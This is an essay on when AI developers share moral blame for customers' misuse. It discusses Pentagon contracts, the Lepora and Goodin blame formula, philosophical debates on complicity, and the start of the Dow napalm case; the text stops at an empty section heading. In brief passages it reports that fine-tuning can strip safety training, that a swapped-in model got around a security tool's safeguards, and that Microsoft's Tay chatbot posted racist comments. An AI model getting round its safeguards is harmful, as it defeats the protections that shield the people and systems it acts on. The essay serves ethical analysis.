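# When AI developers are complicit in what customers do with their models, and when they should refuse

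## What an AI provider supplies and what complicity means

A *provider* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops large AI models and sells the use of them to businesses, governments and individuals. *Downstream use* is whatever those customers, or their own customers, do with the model. The provider does not choose the downstream use and often cannot see it. Most of it is harmless, but a fraudster might use a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, or a security service might have a model search private messages for dissidents. The fraudster and the security service are responsible for what they do. The question is what, if anything, the provider is also responsible for.

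Philosophers treat this as a question about complicity, the responsibility people can incur by helping with wrongs that others commit. Such questions are much older than AI, but an AI provider can help in unusually many ways, and its knowledge and control vary greatly among them. Knowing only that a company sold a customer its model therefore tells us very little about whether the company is complicit.

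### Forms of supply

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on computers that the provider runs or rents. The customer sends a request (a *prompt*) over the internet, through a website or from its own software, and the answer comes back the same way. Because every prompt passes through the provider's system, the provider can check requests, block some of them and close accounts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government, describes the protections on the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Automatic safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a policy that rules out certain applications. A provider can also stop serving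 customers, though this can be expensive. Anthropic wrote in a public statement of February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A provider may also promise business customers not to keep or read their prompts, in which case it has chosen to see less of how they use the model.

Many customers never deal with the provider. They reach the model through a cloud company, or through a firm such as the defence contractor Palantir that builds other companies' models into its own software. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) distinguishes hosts that make a model available, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, from firms that modify it for a particular field such as healthcare. Either kind of intermediary deals with the customer, so the provider relies on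 it to pass on the provider's terms and to learn how the model is used. Emil Michael, a senior official at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive had raised it with a software vendor that worked for the Pentagon. If an intermediary won't drop an offending customer, the provider can stop supplying the intermediary, but then all the intermediary's other customers lose the model too.

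A provider may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network, which the military keeps apart from the public internet. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, since March 2025. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitoring tool on Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot read the prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change anything, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before use. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit". The government had earlier argued that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model through a back door, but backed away from that argument during the case.

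Training is the exception, because the customer receives whatever the provider has trained into the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges in a parallel case noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. So a provider that can't see what its customer is doing can still restrict it. But the provider has to set those restrictions in advance, without knowing the facts that might justify a particular request.

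A classified deployment can also leave the provider with more control than this. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement in which its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. OpenAI can update the stack's classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. If that description is accurate, OpenAI can detect and block much that Anthropic could not.

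Some providers adapt a model to a single customer, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of data, to bring out particular abilities. Adaptation can be benign. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The Pentagon wanted something broader. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in contract papers that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked for such a model. A government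 lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A provider that receives such a request knows who the customer is and roughly what they want to do, and it can decline to do the training. How much it can see or stop afterwards depends on where the model runs.

Providers also supply people. OpenAI's agreement includes engineers with security clearances who work alongside the government's staff. These engineers may learn more about how a model is used than any automatic log would record, and they can object to a task or decline to do it. The company can also withdraw them. But secrecy rules may stop them from telling colleagues without clearance what they have seen, so the company's managers may not know what its engineers know.

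A provider has the least control when it releases a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own machines, where the provider can't see the prompts and has no account to close. A licence may forbid some uses, but enforcing it requires someone to discover the breach and go to court. Restrictions from training are weak protection too. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning removed a model's safety training at fairly low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact. Trusilo and Danks (2024) give a military example in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*. Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used an open model from the research group EleutherAI to describe the situation on the ground and propose courses of action. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence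 that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict.

### What the Pentagon's contracts involve

A military contract can combine several of these forms. When the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, it wrote in general terms about using the companies' technology and talent. More detail came out through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted.

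Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies agreed to comment on those plans, brief officials on what their models could do and were likely to do next, and forecast the risks. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. Google was also to report on how adversaries of the United States use AI.

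An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, went further by providing for company engineers to work within the military. It allowed their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or field. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, the one most relevant to compare with OpenAI's public description of its safeguards. The papers released so far on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' documents about classified networks.

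Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract's provisions support her claim that they worked closely. They are weaker evidence about targeting and killing, because the government redacted the descriptions of what it later added to the order, and because a contract shows only what the parties agreed to do. Still, a company that receives briefings on military missions can hardly claim it had no idea what its model was for.

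A provider may still know nothing about a particular operation. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

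### Wrongdoers, helpers and contract terms

The *principal wrongdoer* is the person or body that commits the wrong. If a police force uses a model to identify peaceful demonstrators in photographs and then jails them, the police force is the principal wrongdoer. *Complicity* means contributing to someone else's wrong in a way that the contributor can be held responsible for. A provider that knew about the planned arrests when it tuned the model for those photographs would be complicit in the jailings.

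Complicity therefore requires that someone else does wrong. Suppose a provider sells hospitals a model that it never tested, and a careful doctor follows the model's advice and gives a patient the wrong dose. The provider has done wrong, but it isn't complicit, because the doctor did nothing wrong.

A *usage restriction* is a term in a contract or policy that forbids certain uses of a model. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Under the *any lawful use* standard, the customer may do anything with the model that the law allows. If an agency can legally buy people's location records from data brokers, it may use the model to analyze them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put this standard into every Pentagon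 contract for AI services, and Anthropic refused to accept the demand in full. Many wrong acts are lawful, especially where a technology is newer than the law that governs it, and a provider that accepts the standard with no further terms lets the customer decide whether to commit them.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about such contracts often conflate three questions: whether the customer's act was wrong, whether the provider shares the blame for it, and whether the provider should have refused the work. Answering yes to one does not settle the next.

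Trusilo and Danks argue that developers bear some responsibility for any use of their systems that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend it. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If that person has never heard of the machine, they are not to blame for the death. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame, even if they refuse to think about where the rock will land. Trusilo and Danks think AI developers are more like the rock thrower, because it is common knowledge that civilian AI ends up in conflicts. They call this responsibility *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something removes it. Developers might reduce it by testing what their models could do in a conflict, putting a digital watermark in the weights, and monitoring and reporting such uses.

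Developers can foresee that somebody will use their models in some conflict, but this does little to establish blame, because it is not yet foreseeing a wrong. Nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for a murder committed with a hammer, even though manufacturers know that a few of their hammers will end up as weapons. Foreseeability alone therefore cannot explain why an AI developer might be to blame when a hammer manufacturer is not. The way each product is supplied explains more of the difference. No hammer manufacturer inspects each blow, reshapes the tool for one buyer or sends staff to help with the work, but some AI providers do the equivalent of all three. A developer that has released its weights is more like the hammer manufacturer, except that it chose to give up control it could have kept. Philosophers disagree about how much blame follows from a given contribution made with a given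 degree of knowledge.

Whether to refuse a customer is a separate question from complicity. Blame concerns something that has already happened, whereas a provider has to accept or refuse work before anyone knows how the customer will behave. It can have good reason to refuse even if nobody intends any wrong. One of Anthropic's arguments to the Pentagon was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which, if sound, applies even to a customer with good aims. Conversely, a provider with millions of customers can be certain that some of them are fraudsters, but it does not follow that it should close the service to everyone else.

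For military customers, the first question has to be answered case by case. Pacifists think all military use is wrong, but most people accept that a state may defend itself and its allies, and if it may do that, it may use software to do it. Much of the work is also nonviolent. Fortune (2024) described a lot of the Pentagon's AI work as routine tasks that any office would gladly hand over to a machine. Even target identification can be right or wrong depending on the target. The same model, given the same instruction, can help an officer find a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city or mark a school for bombing.

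The first question therefore needs a separate answer for each use, and that answer will often depend on facts about the target, the precautions and the war itself. A provider whose model runs on a classified network may have none of these facts. The public and Congress often lack them too, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has questioned whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor privately owned systems. So providers mostly judge kinds of use in advance, as Anthropic did when it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans.

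## How much blame a supplier bears for a customer's wrong

Most people who think a supplier can share the blame for a customer's wrong also think its share can be large or small. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin worked out the fullest account of what the share depends on. They were thinking mainly of aid workers, who often have to deal with armed men to reach the sick or hungry people those men control. Their account also applies fairly well to software companies, because a company whose software ends up with a militia is in much the same position as an aid agency whose food does.

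### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a low bar for complicity. A helper is complicit if it voluntarily does something that contributes to a wrong, knowing that it is contributing and that the act is wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. The helper need not join in the wrong or want it to succeed. Someone who gives a Boy Scout money for his troop's project, for example, contributes to the project without joining the troop. Likewise, a provider that sells a model to a police force, knowing that the police will use it to jail peaceful demonstrators, contributes to the jailings even if the provider would much prefer that they use the model for something else.

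Clearing this bar only means that the provider has "a case to answer". How serious the case is depends on four factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, combines in a formula:

blame = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

The *responsibility factor* (RF) covers how freely the helper acted, whether it knew that it was contributing and whether it knew that the act was wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, RF is zero and so is the blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than coercion, because Lepora and Goodin also count what the helper could and should have known. A supplier isn't to blame for failing to know what it had no way of finding out, but this leaves open how hard it has to look, which was at issue in Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence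 unit.

The *badness factor* (BF) is how bad the wrong was, not how bad the wrongdoer was. Suppose Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has done something worse than Sam has, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Likewise, if a conscript uses a model to pick out villagers for execution because his commander will shoot him if he refuses, the conscript may have an excuse, but his excuse doesn't extend to the company that knowingly supplied the model.

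The *contribution factor* (CF) has the most parts, and the main one is centrality. To calculate it, Lepora and Goodin weight each way the wrong might come about by its probability, then work out what proportion need the helper's contribution. Suppose a security service is going to search private messages for dissidents. There is a 60% chance that it will use one provider's model, a 30% chance that it will use a rival's and a 10% chance that it will use clerks. The first provider's centrality is then 0.6. The calculation uses the probabilities at the moment of decision, so the figure stays at 0.6 even if the service ends up using the clerks.

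A supplier also bears more blame if few further choices stand between its contribution and the wrong, and if the contribution is hard to undo. For AI providers, these two factors can conflict. When a provider releases a model's weights, other people must make many choices before anyone is harmed, but the provider can never take the weights back. A provider that hosts its model is closer to what its customers do, but it can cut off their access at any time.

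The helper's part in the planning matters too. A scientist who helps draw up the plan for a nuclear bomb is a "plan-maker", while one who does a technical job on it for pay, to someone else's specification, is only a "plan-taker", though both are complicit. Helpers also differ in how closely they respond to what the wrongdoer is doing. An engineer who sits beside the customer and repairs the system whenever an operation runs into trouble contributes more than one who delivers the software and leaves. A supplier's later conduct can also count, because renewing the contract without objection after learning of an abuse may make the next abuse easier.

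*Shared purpose* (SP) is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants. It comes in degrees, because people often act for several reasons at once. A company might want its fee and also want the customer to win the war. (This assumes that a company can want or know things at all, as distinct from its staff, which the protests over Google's Pentagon work bring into question.)

The formula applies only to helpers. People who adopt the plan as their own and carry out part of the wrong are *co-principals*, which is worse. The summary of the book classes a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm as a helper, but classes consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. A provider that adapts a model for one customer may therefore be close to being a co-principal.

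### Two invented providers

None of these factors has a natural unit, but made-up numbers between 0 and 1 show how the formula behaves. Suppose a militia uses AI to plan unlawful attacks on civilians. One provider sold it an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model, which was one of many tools the militia used. This provider missed some warning signs but did not want to contribute to the attacks. Another provider fine-tuned a model for the militia's targeting, knew the targets were unlawful, and somewhat wanted the militia to win.

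| | General-purpose seller | Provider that tunes for unlawful targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Badness of the wrong (BF) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0.3 |
| RF × BF × CF | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| RF × SP | 0 | 0.3 |
| Blame | 0.04 | 0.78 |

The scores don't measure how many times more blameworthy one provider is than another, even though the second score is almost twenty times the first. Nobody can tell whether the attacks rate 0.8 or 0.9. The total also doesn't stay between 0 and 1, since it reaches 2 when every factor is 1.

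The order of the two scores is more trustworthy. The general-purpose seller's score would rise to 0.24 if it knew everything and contributed three times as much, and the other provider's would fall to 0.48 if it shared none of the militia's purposes. Even with both changes, the other provider would still be more to blame, and also halving its responsibility or its contribution would only make the two scores equal.

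Going through the factors also helps people find out what they disagree about. If one person thinks the second provider deserves a great deal of blame and another thinks it deserves little, they might find that they differ only over how much the tuning helped. A review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, described the framework as "a bit clunky" but likely to be useful for this kind of thinking.

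The formula is hard to apply to suppliers with a great many customers, because it scores a single contribution to a single wrong. A general-purpose provider may contribute slightly to a thousand small frauds. If each scores 0.01, they add up to 10, far more than the score for tuning a model to kill civilians. That total seems wrong, but so does ignoring the number of frauds, because a provider that could stop most of them with a cheap filter, and doesn't bother, is worse than one that lets a single fraud through. The formula has no rule for combining scores, and a good one is hard to think of.

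The second half of the formula has a plainer fault. It doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, as the first half does with contribution, so wanting a trivial wrong to succeed adds as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed. For example, two providers might both have an RF of 1, a CF of 0.1 and an SP of 0.5. If one helps a customer forge parking permits (BF 0.1) and the other helps with a massacre (BF 1), the formula gives 0.51 for the permits and 0.6 for the massacre.

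Lepora and Goodin argue that helpers who approve of the wrong and share its purposes "are even worse" than those who merely know about it. That explains why shared purpose should count. It may also explain why shared purpose has a term separate from contribution, since someone who is eager for a massacre is dreadful even if they can do little to help. But it doesn't explain why that term leaves out how bad the wrong is, so that eagerness for a massacre counts the same as eagerness for a minor wrong.

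A better defence is that a wrongdoer's purpose can be less bad than the act. An army might bomb a hospital to end a siege. A supplier that also wants the siege to end shares the army's purpose without wanting any patients dead, so weighting that purpose by the badness of the bombing would be too harsh on the supplier. But this supports giving purposes their own measure of badness, which the formula lacks.

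The simplest fix is to apply badness to every term: blame = RF × BF × (CF + SP). The permit forger's supplier then scores 0.06, and the supplier in the massacre case scores 0.6. The provider that tuned the targeting model drops only from 0.78 to 0.72, so the choice of formula makes little difference for grave wrongs.

### Whether the supplier has to make a difference

Suppliers often argue that they made no difference, because the customer would have done the same thing without them. Whether this is any defence depends partly on whether an accomplice has to cause anything, and philosophers disagree about that.

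The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that taking part in a wrong is enough to share the blame for it. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which some 8,000 airmen started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. There were so many planes that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been missing. So if people answer only for the difference they make, no airman has anything to answer for. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds a similar problem in genocide, which seems to be a different wrong from all the individual murders put together, and one that no single killer is guilty of.

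Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, bases accountability on *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. Under his Complicity Principle, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. The airmen intended to do their part in the raid, so each is accountable for the firestorm. Lawson thinks the principle is a good starting point but should cover more people.

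Under this principle, a provider that shares no plan with its customer bears less blame. A company that sells a chatbot subscription to a fraudster isn't taking part in the fraud, because it doesn't know about it. But the provider that tunes a model for unlawful targeting knows it is building part of the militia's targeting system, so it takes part even if it cares only about the fee.

Many real cases are in between, and the answer depends on how one describes the joint project. A company whose engineers work at a military headquarters intends to help support the headquarters, but it is unclear whether the company also takes part in an unlawful strike that the headquarters orders. Kutz himself worries about people who fail or refuse to see what their work contributes to. The principle is too lenient if the company can avoid accountability by describing its work narrowly, but if any description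 counts, however broad, the company is accountable for everything the headquarters does.

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz confuses participating with contributing. If Britain had borrowed ships from a neutral United States during its war with Germany, the Americans would have contributed to the British war effort without joining the war. Unlike Kutz, Lepora and Goodin regard the airmen as co-principals, because their flights together made up the firebombing. If that is right, we can learn little about suppliers from Dresden. An AI provider is more like the firm that made the bombsights, and it is far from obvious that anyone there intended to do their part in burning Dresden.

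John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, takes the opposite side in *Complicity and Causality* (2007). He holds that accomplices always contribute causally to the wrong, through the principal wrongdoer. If I pay a hitman to kill my enemy, my payment leads to the death, even though the hitman chose freely to take the job. I am an accomplice rather than the killer because my contribution runs through his act. The help need not be necessary. If a burglar uses borrowed tools, their owner contributes to that burglary, even if the burglar might have got in some other way. Gardner thinks a similar point defeats the arms dealer's excuse that somebody else would have made the sale. But if the help has no effect on the principal at all, it is only a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

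On Gardner's account, a provider can be complicit without sharing a plan with the customer. If its model wrote a fraudster's letters, the provider contributed to the fraud and has to justify that contribution. Whether it is also to blame depends on what it knew and intended, which Gardner mostly leaves aside.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, goes further and doubts that ordinary complicity is anything more than causing harm. Suppose I want an innocent man dead. I could ask a friend to kill him, with a 60% chance that the friend will do it, or I could build a machine that has a 60% chance of working. If the man dies, Bazargan-Forward thinks I am liable on exactly the same basis either way, even though the friend decides whether to kill and the machine doesn't. If so, a provider can't claim less blame just because its customer chose freely. It can still do so if the sale was very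 unlikely to lead to harm.

In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) replied to Gardner with the case of US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not protect large groups of detainees. Much of the abuse of detainees would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and some of it may have happened before they wrote the memoranda. Kutz still thinks the lawyers were accomplices. He also argues that the law already punishes help that turns out not to be needed, such as a spare set of tools that a burglar carries in case the first set breaks. On his view, an accomplice's help only has to be of a kind that might have made a difference.

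A backup AI model is much like the spare tools. Suppose an agency carries out an unlawful operation with one provider's model and keeps a second provider's model ready in case of an outage, which never comes. On Gardner's view, the second provider is not complicit unless having a backup emboldened the agency. On Kutz's view, it is complicit if it meant to help. Lepora and Goodin also count help held in reserve. In their example, a backup assassin is not needed because her colleague's shot is fatal, but they still treat her contribution as potentially essential because his gun might have jammed. Potential contribution is the more useful standard for a company deciding whether to sign a contract, because the company cannot know in advance whether there will be an outage.

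If almost anything can count as help, the helper's state of mind has to be the main limit on complicity. Kutz wrote in 2007 that British law held an accomplice liable for knowing that an act would tend to help a crime, while the dominant American rule required the accomplice to want the crime to succeed. A provider that knew it was helping a customer commit a crime, but didn't care whether the crime succeeded, would have been liable only under the British rule. That rule seems closer to the moral truth. Someone who sells petrol to a man who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house can't excuse himself by saying he only wanted the money.

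The original argument from Dresden also has a weak step, because an airman can be part of the cause of the fire even if the city would have burned without him. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, it would be absurd to conclude that neither gunman had anything to do with his death. Outcomes like this, with more causes than they need, are called *overdetermined*. Some philosophers conclude that a cause need not make any difference to whether its effect happens. Others say that it must make a difference to whether, when or how the effect happens. Each airman passes that looser test, because without his bombs the fire would have spread a little differently. This rebuts the claim that the airmen caused nothing, but passing the test isn't enough to make someone a cause in any sense that matters morally, since a cook whose late breakfast delayed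 an airman would pass it too. A small share of a catastrophe can still be very bad, because even a tiny fraction of the deaths at Dresden is several people.

This reply is important for AI because many of the harms it might do involve no group. For example, thousands of unconnected swindlers, using models from ten providers, might send a pension office so many forged claims that it has to close. No single provider would have made the difference, and none would have shared a plan with anyone. It is more sensible to say that all the providers contributed, and then to ask what each knew and could have done. If complicity required taking part in a group's project, and causing something required making the difference, no provider would be to blame, and neither would the owners of trawlers that together empty a fishing ground.

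Causation still can't easily explain one kind of case. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects donations from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin, and raises far more than he needs. One donor's money is never spent, so she caused nothing, yet she seems liable for murder. Bazargan-Forward argues that people who join such a scheme authorise others to act on their behalf, and so become liable for what those others do. In an ordinary sale, the provider doesn't authorise its customer to act on its behalf, so a provider that shares no plan with its customer is answerable, if at all, for what it contributed.

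### What the supplier should have foreseen

Trusilo and Danks do not require a developer to know much about a customer's use of its model to be responsible for it. Their standard is reasonable foreseeability, which covers propaganda campaigns and sifting data from phones as well as combat. But developers can reduce or even remove their responsibility through testing, watermarks and monitoring.

The testing would measure how much the model adds to people's abilities. Panels of novices and experts would use it for the same task, so that testers could see, for instance, how far it helps college students plan an operation as well as experienced commanders do. Developers would hide the watermarks in both the model's output and its weights. An investigator who obtained a misused copy could then trace it to its maker, although Trusilo and Danks knew of no such watermark for weights when they wrote.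 Developers would also report any uses in conflict that they found to a government clearing house, which would warn other companies. If activists reported forged election material, for example, a company that recognised its watermark could restrict access to the model and improve its tests.

Not all of these measures clearly reduce blame. Testing gives the developer knowledge it lacked. If a company discovers that its model makes students almost as good as officers at planning an ambush, and then sells it unchanged, it is more to blame than if the risk had been impossible to discover. Skipping the test wouldn't have reduced its blame, since it could and should have known about the risk. The company has to act on the result to reduce its blame, by changing the model or by being more careful about who gets it. Watermarks have a similar limitation. They are useful only after someone has misused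 the model, though they may help the developer find out whom to cut off.

Monitoring does more, because it can reveal what a customer is doing in time to stop it. But it is impossible where the provider cannot see the prompts, as with Anthropic's models on classified networks, and it intrudes on users' privacy. Trusilo and Danks reject privacy objections on the ground that companies already make money from their users' data, but other companies' intrusions are a poor reason for a provider to read what doctors and lawyers type into its model.

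The more basic worry is that almost every use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts and one in ten thousand belongs to a fraudster. The provider can be confident that it has about a thousand fraudsters among its customers, and even more confident that any particular customer isn't one. If foreseeing the frauds only means knowing that some will happen, the provider is responsible for all of them, and banks, telephone companies and envelope manufacturers are responsible for their customers' frauds too. But if the provider has to know which customers are fraudsters, it isn't responsible for any of the frauds until someone identifies those customers.

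One solution is to have the two kinds of foresight support different duties. Knowing that there are a thousand fraudsters somewhere is a reason to build filters, look for suspicious patterns and make it easy to report abuse. If some frauds still get through, the provider is to blame only for those that ordinary care would have stopped. Knowing that a particular account belongs to a fraudster is a reason to close it, and a provider that keeps serving the account is complicit in what the fraudster does next. This fits much of Trusilo and Danks's view, on which developers can discharge their responsibility by taking precautions. Basing a duty of care on foreseeability is also much more plausible than making providers share the blame for every misuse they could have predicted.

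It also explains why a provider can't always use large numbers as an excuse. Suppose its only customer is a ministry that has used every surveillance tool it ever bought against journalists. The provider can foresee how the ministry will use the next tool, even without evidence about a particular search.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a stricter default. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains his view that many small acts, neither good nor evil in themselves, can add up to a serious harm. On this view, everyone who helped cause the harm bears full responsibility, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override it. If an immigration office wrongly deports someone on a model's recommendation, the model's provider, the cloud company, the firm that wrote the software and the office all start out fully responsible.

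Happe and colleagues test this on software that breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses. Suppose a toolmaker builds in the best safeguards available to keep the software from attacking systems it has no permission to test. Later, a user replaces the AI model inside it with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The toolmaker helped cause the resulting harm, but blaming it would mean treating it as guilty from a time when it could neither foresee nor prevent that harm. AI providers will more often be the ones who release the more capable model. They have less of an excuse than the toolmaker, because they can expect that other companies have built safeguards around the old model and that some of these will fail with the new one.

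*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that sharing responsibility among everyone also leaves open how to divide it. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 but had to shut it down because it began to post racist comments after interacting with users. One analysis assigned responsibility mainly to the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it, but it isn't clear why the users should be much less responsible.

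Floridi's default makes more sense if the question is who should prevent the next harm. Making everyone on a farm fully responsible for shutting the gate is a good rule, because then nobody can assume that someone else has shut it. But if the cows get out, it doesn't follow that everyone is equally to blame.

### Blameworthy and still right

A supplier can deserve blame for helping with a wrong and still have been right to help. This is why Lepora and Goodin say their formula measures *pro tanto* blameworthiness, the blame an act attracts in one respect, before anyone asks whether it was justified overall. The formula leaves out any good the act did and what would have happened without it.

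Lepora and Goodin apply this to the camps for Rwandan refugees in neighbouring countries between 1994 and 1996. The more than two million people who had fled Rwanda included soldiers and militiamen who had just carried out the genocide of the Tutsi. These men took control of camps, used the refugees as human shields and diverted the aid. The UN refugee agency had militia leaders draw up the lists of who should receive food. The aid organisations knew, or could and should have known, that their supplies were strengthening these men. When cholera broke out in the camp at Goma, people died in enormous numbers. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees, but were still right to treat the refugees at the height of the epidemic. In other cases, they think, the harm of strengthening the militias would outweigh the good of the aid, and the organisations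 should stay out.

That doesn't mean everything the organisations did was justified. Treating cholera patients is easier to defend than letting a militia decide who gets food. A provider can have to make the same distinction within a single contract. It might be right to supply a repressive government's health ministry with a model that helps plan vaccinations, and wrong to let the secret police use the same account.

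Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong is still bad even when it is outweighed, so they reject the view that a doctor who only wants to save lives does no wrong at all. Gardner is more sympathetic to the idea that a justified helper is no accomplice, since he thinks we sometimes have to decide whether the help was justified before we can call it complicity. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "complicity", but a company that accepts that it is complicit still has a reason to look for ways to contribute less, even if it thinks it was right to take the work.

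So the score alone doesn't show whether a provider should have refused. A provider might score high because its model protects an army while the army commits a crime, but supplying the model might still be right if it also helps the army shoot down missiles aimed at a city. A company that offers a tool for imitating strangers' voices might score low because it contributes little to any one fraud, but selling the tool may still be wrong if hardly anyone has a good use for it, since there is then little benefit to weigh against the frauds.

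The review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, predicted that some readers would find this approach too liberal and too concerned with consequences. That worry is stronger for companies than for aid organisations, because almost any sale benefits someone, and the company weighing the good against the harm is paid if it sells.

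## Dow Chemical and napalm, 1965 to 1969

Napalm is petrol thickened into a jelly that sticks to whatever it hits and keeps burning. Chemists at Harvard developed it in 1942, and American aircraft dropped it on Japan and later on Korea. During the Vietnam War its main manufacturer was Dow Chemical, a Michigan firm known until then mostly for Saran Wrap, a plastic food wrap. Students across the United States demanded that Dow stop making napalm. The case is in one way simpler than the disputes over AI, because Dow made the product to order for a single customer and everyone knew what it was for.

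### How Dow became the only supplier

In 1965 the Air Force adopted napalm B, a new recipe that used the plastic polystyrene as a main ingredient. The Pentagon invited bids from the 17 American companies that made polystyrene, and Dow was among the winners. Dow's senior managers apparently didn't know about the contract when the company signed it, because it was so minor, according to *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, Propes's article on napalm manufacture in southern California. The other manufacturers gave up napalm B in response to protests and bad publicity, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By 1967 Dow was the only manufacturer left.

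The military's use of napalm in Vietnam rose from under 2,000 tons in 1964 to 54,000 in 1966, according to one of several estimates the historian Robert Neer collected in his *Supplementary Notes* to a book on the weapon. Another estimate puts the total for the whole war at 400,000 tons, more than eight times what American aircraft had dropped in the Second World War and Korea combined.

Napalm was a small part of Dow's business. Dow's president, H. D. Doan, wrote in a 1967 statement that it had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than 0.5% of sales. The journalist Seymour Hersh studied Pentagon budgets and estimated at least $18 million for ten months of napalm-related work. Part of the gap may come from polystyrene, which Dow also sold to the military under separate contracts. Even Hersh's figure is under 2% of Dow's annual sales, which exceeded $1 billion.

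### The campus protests

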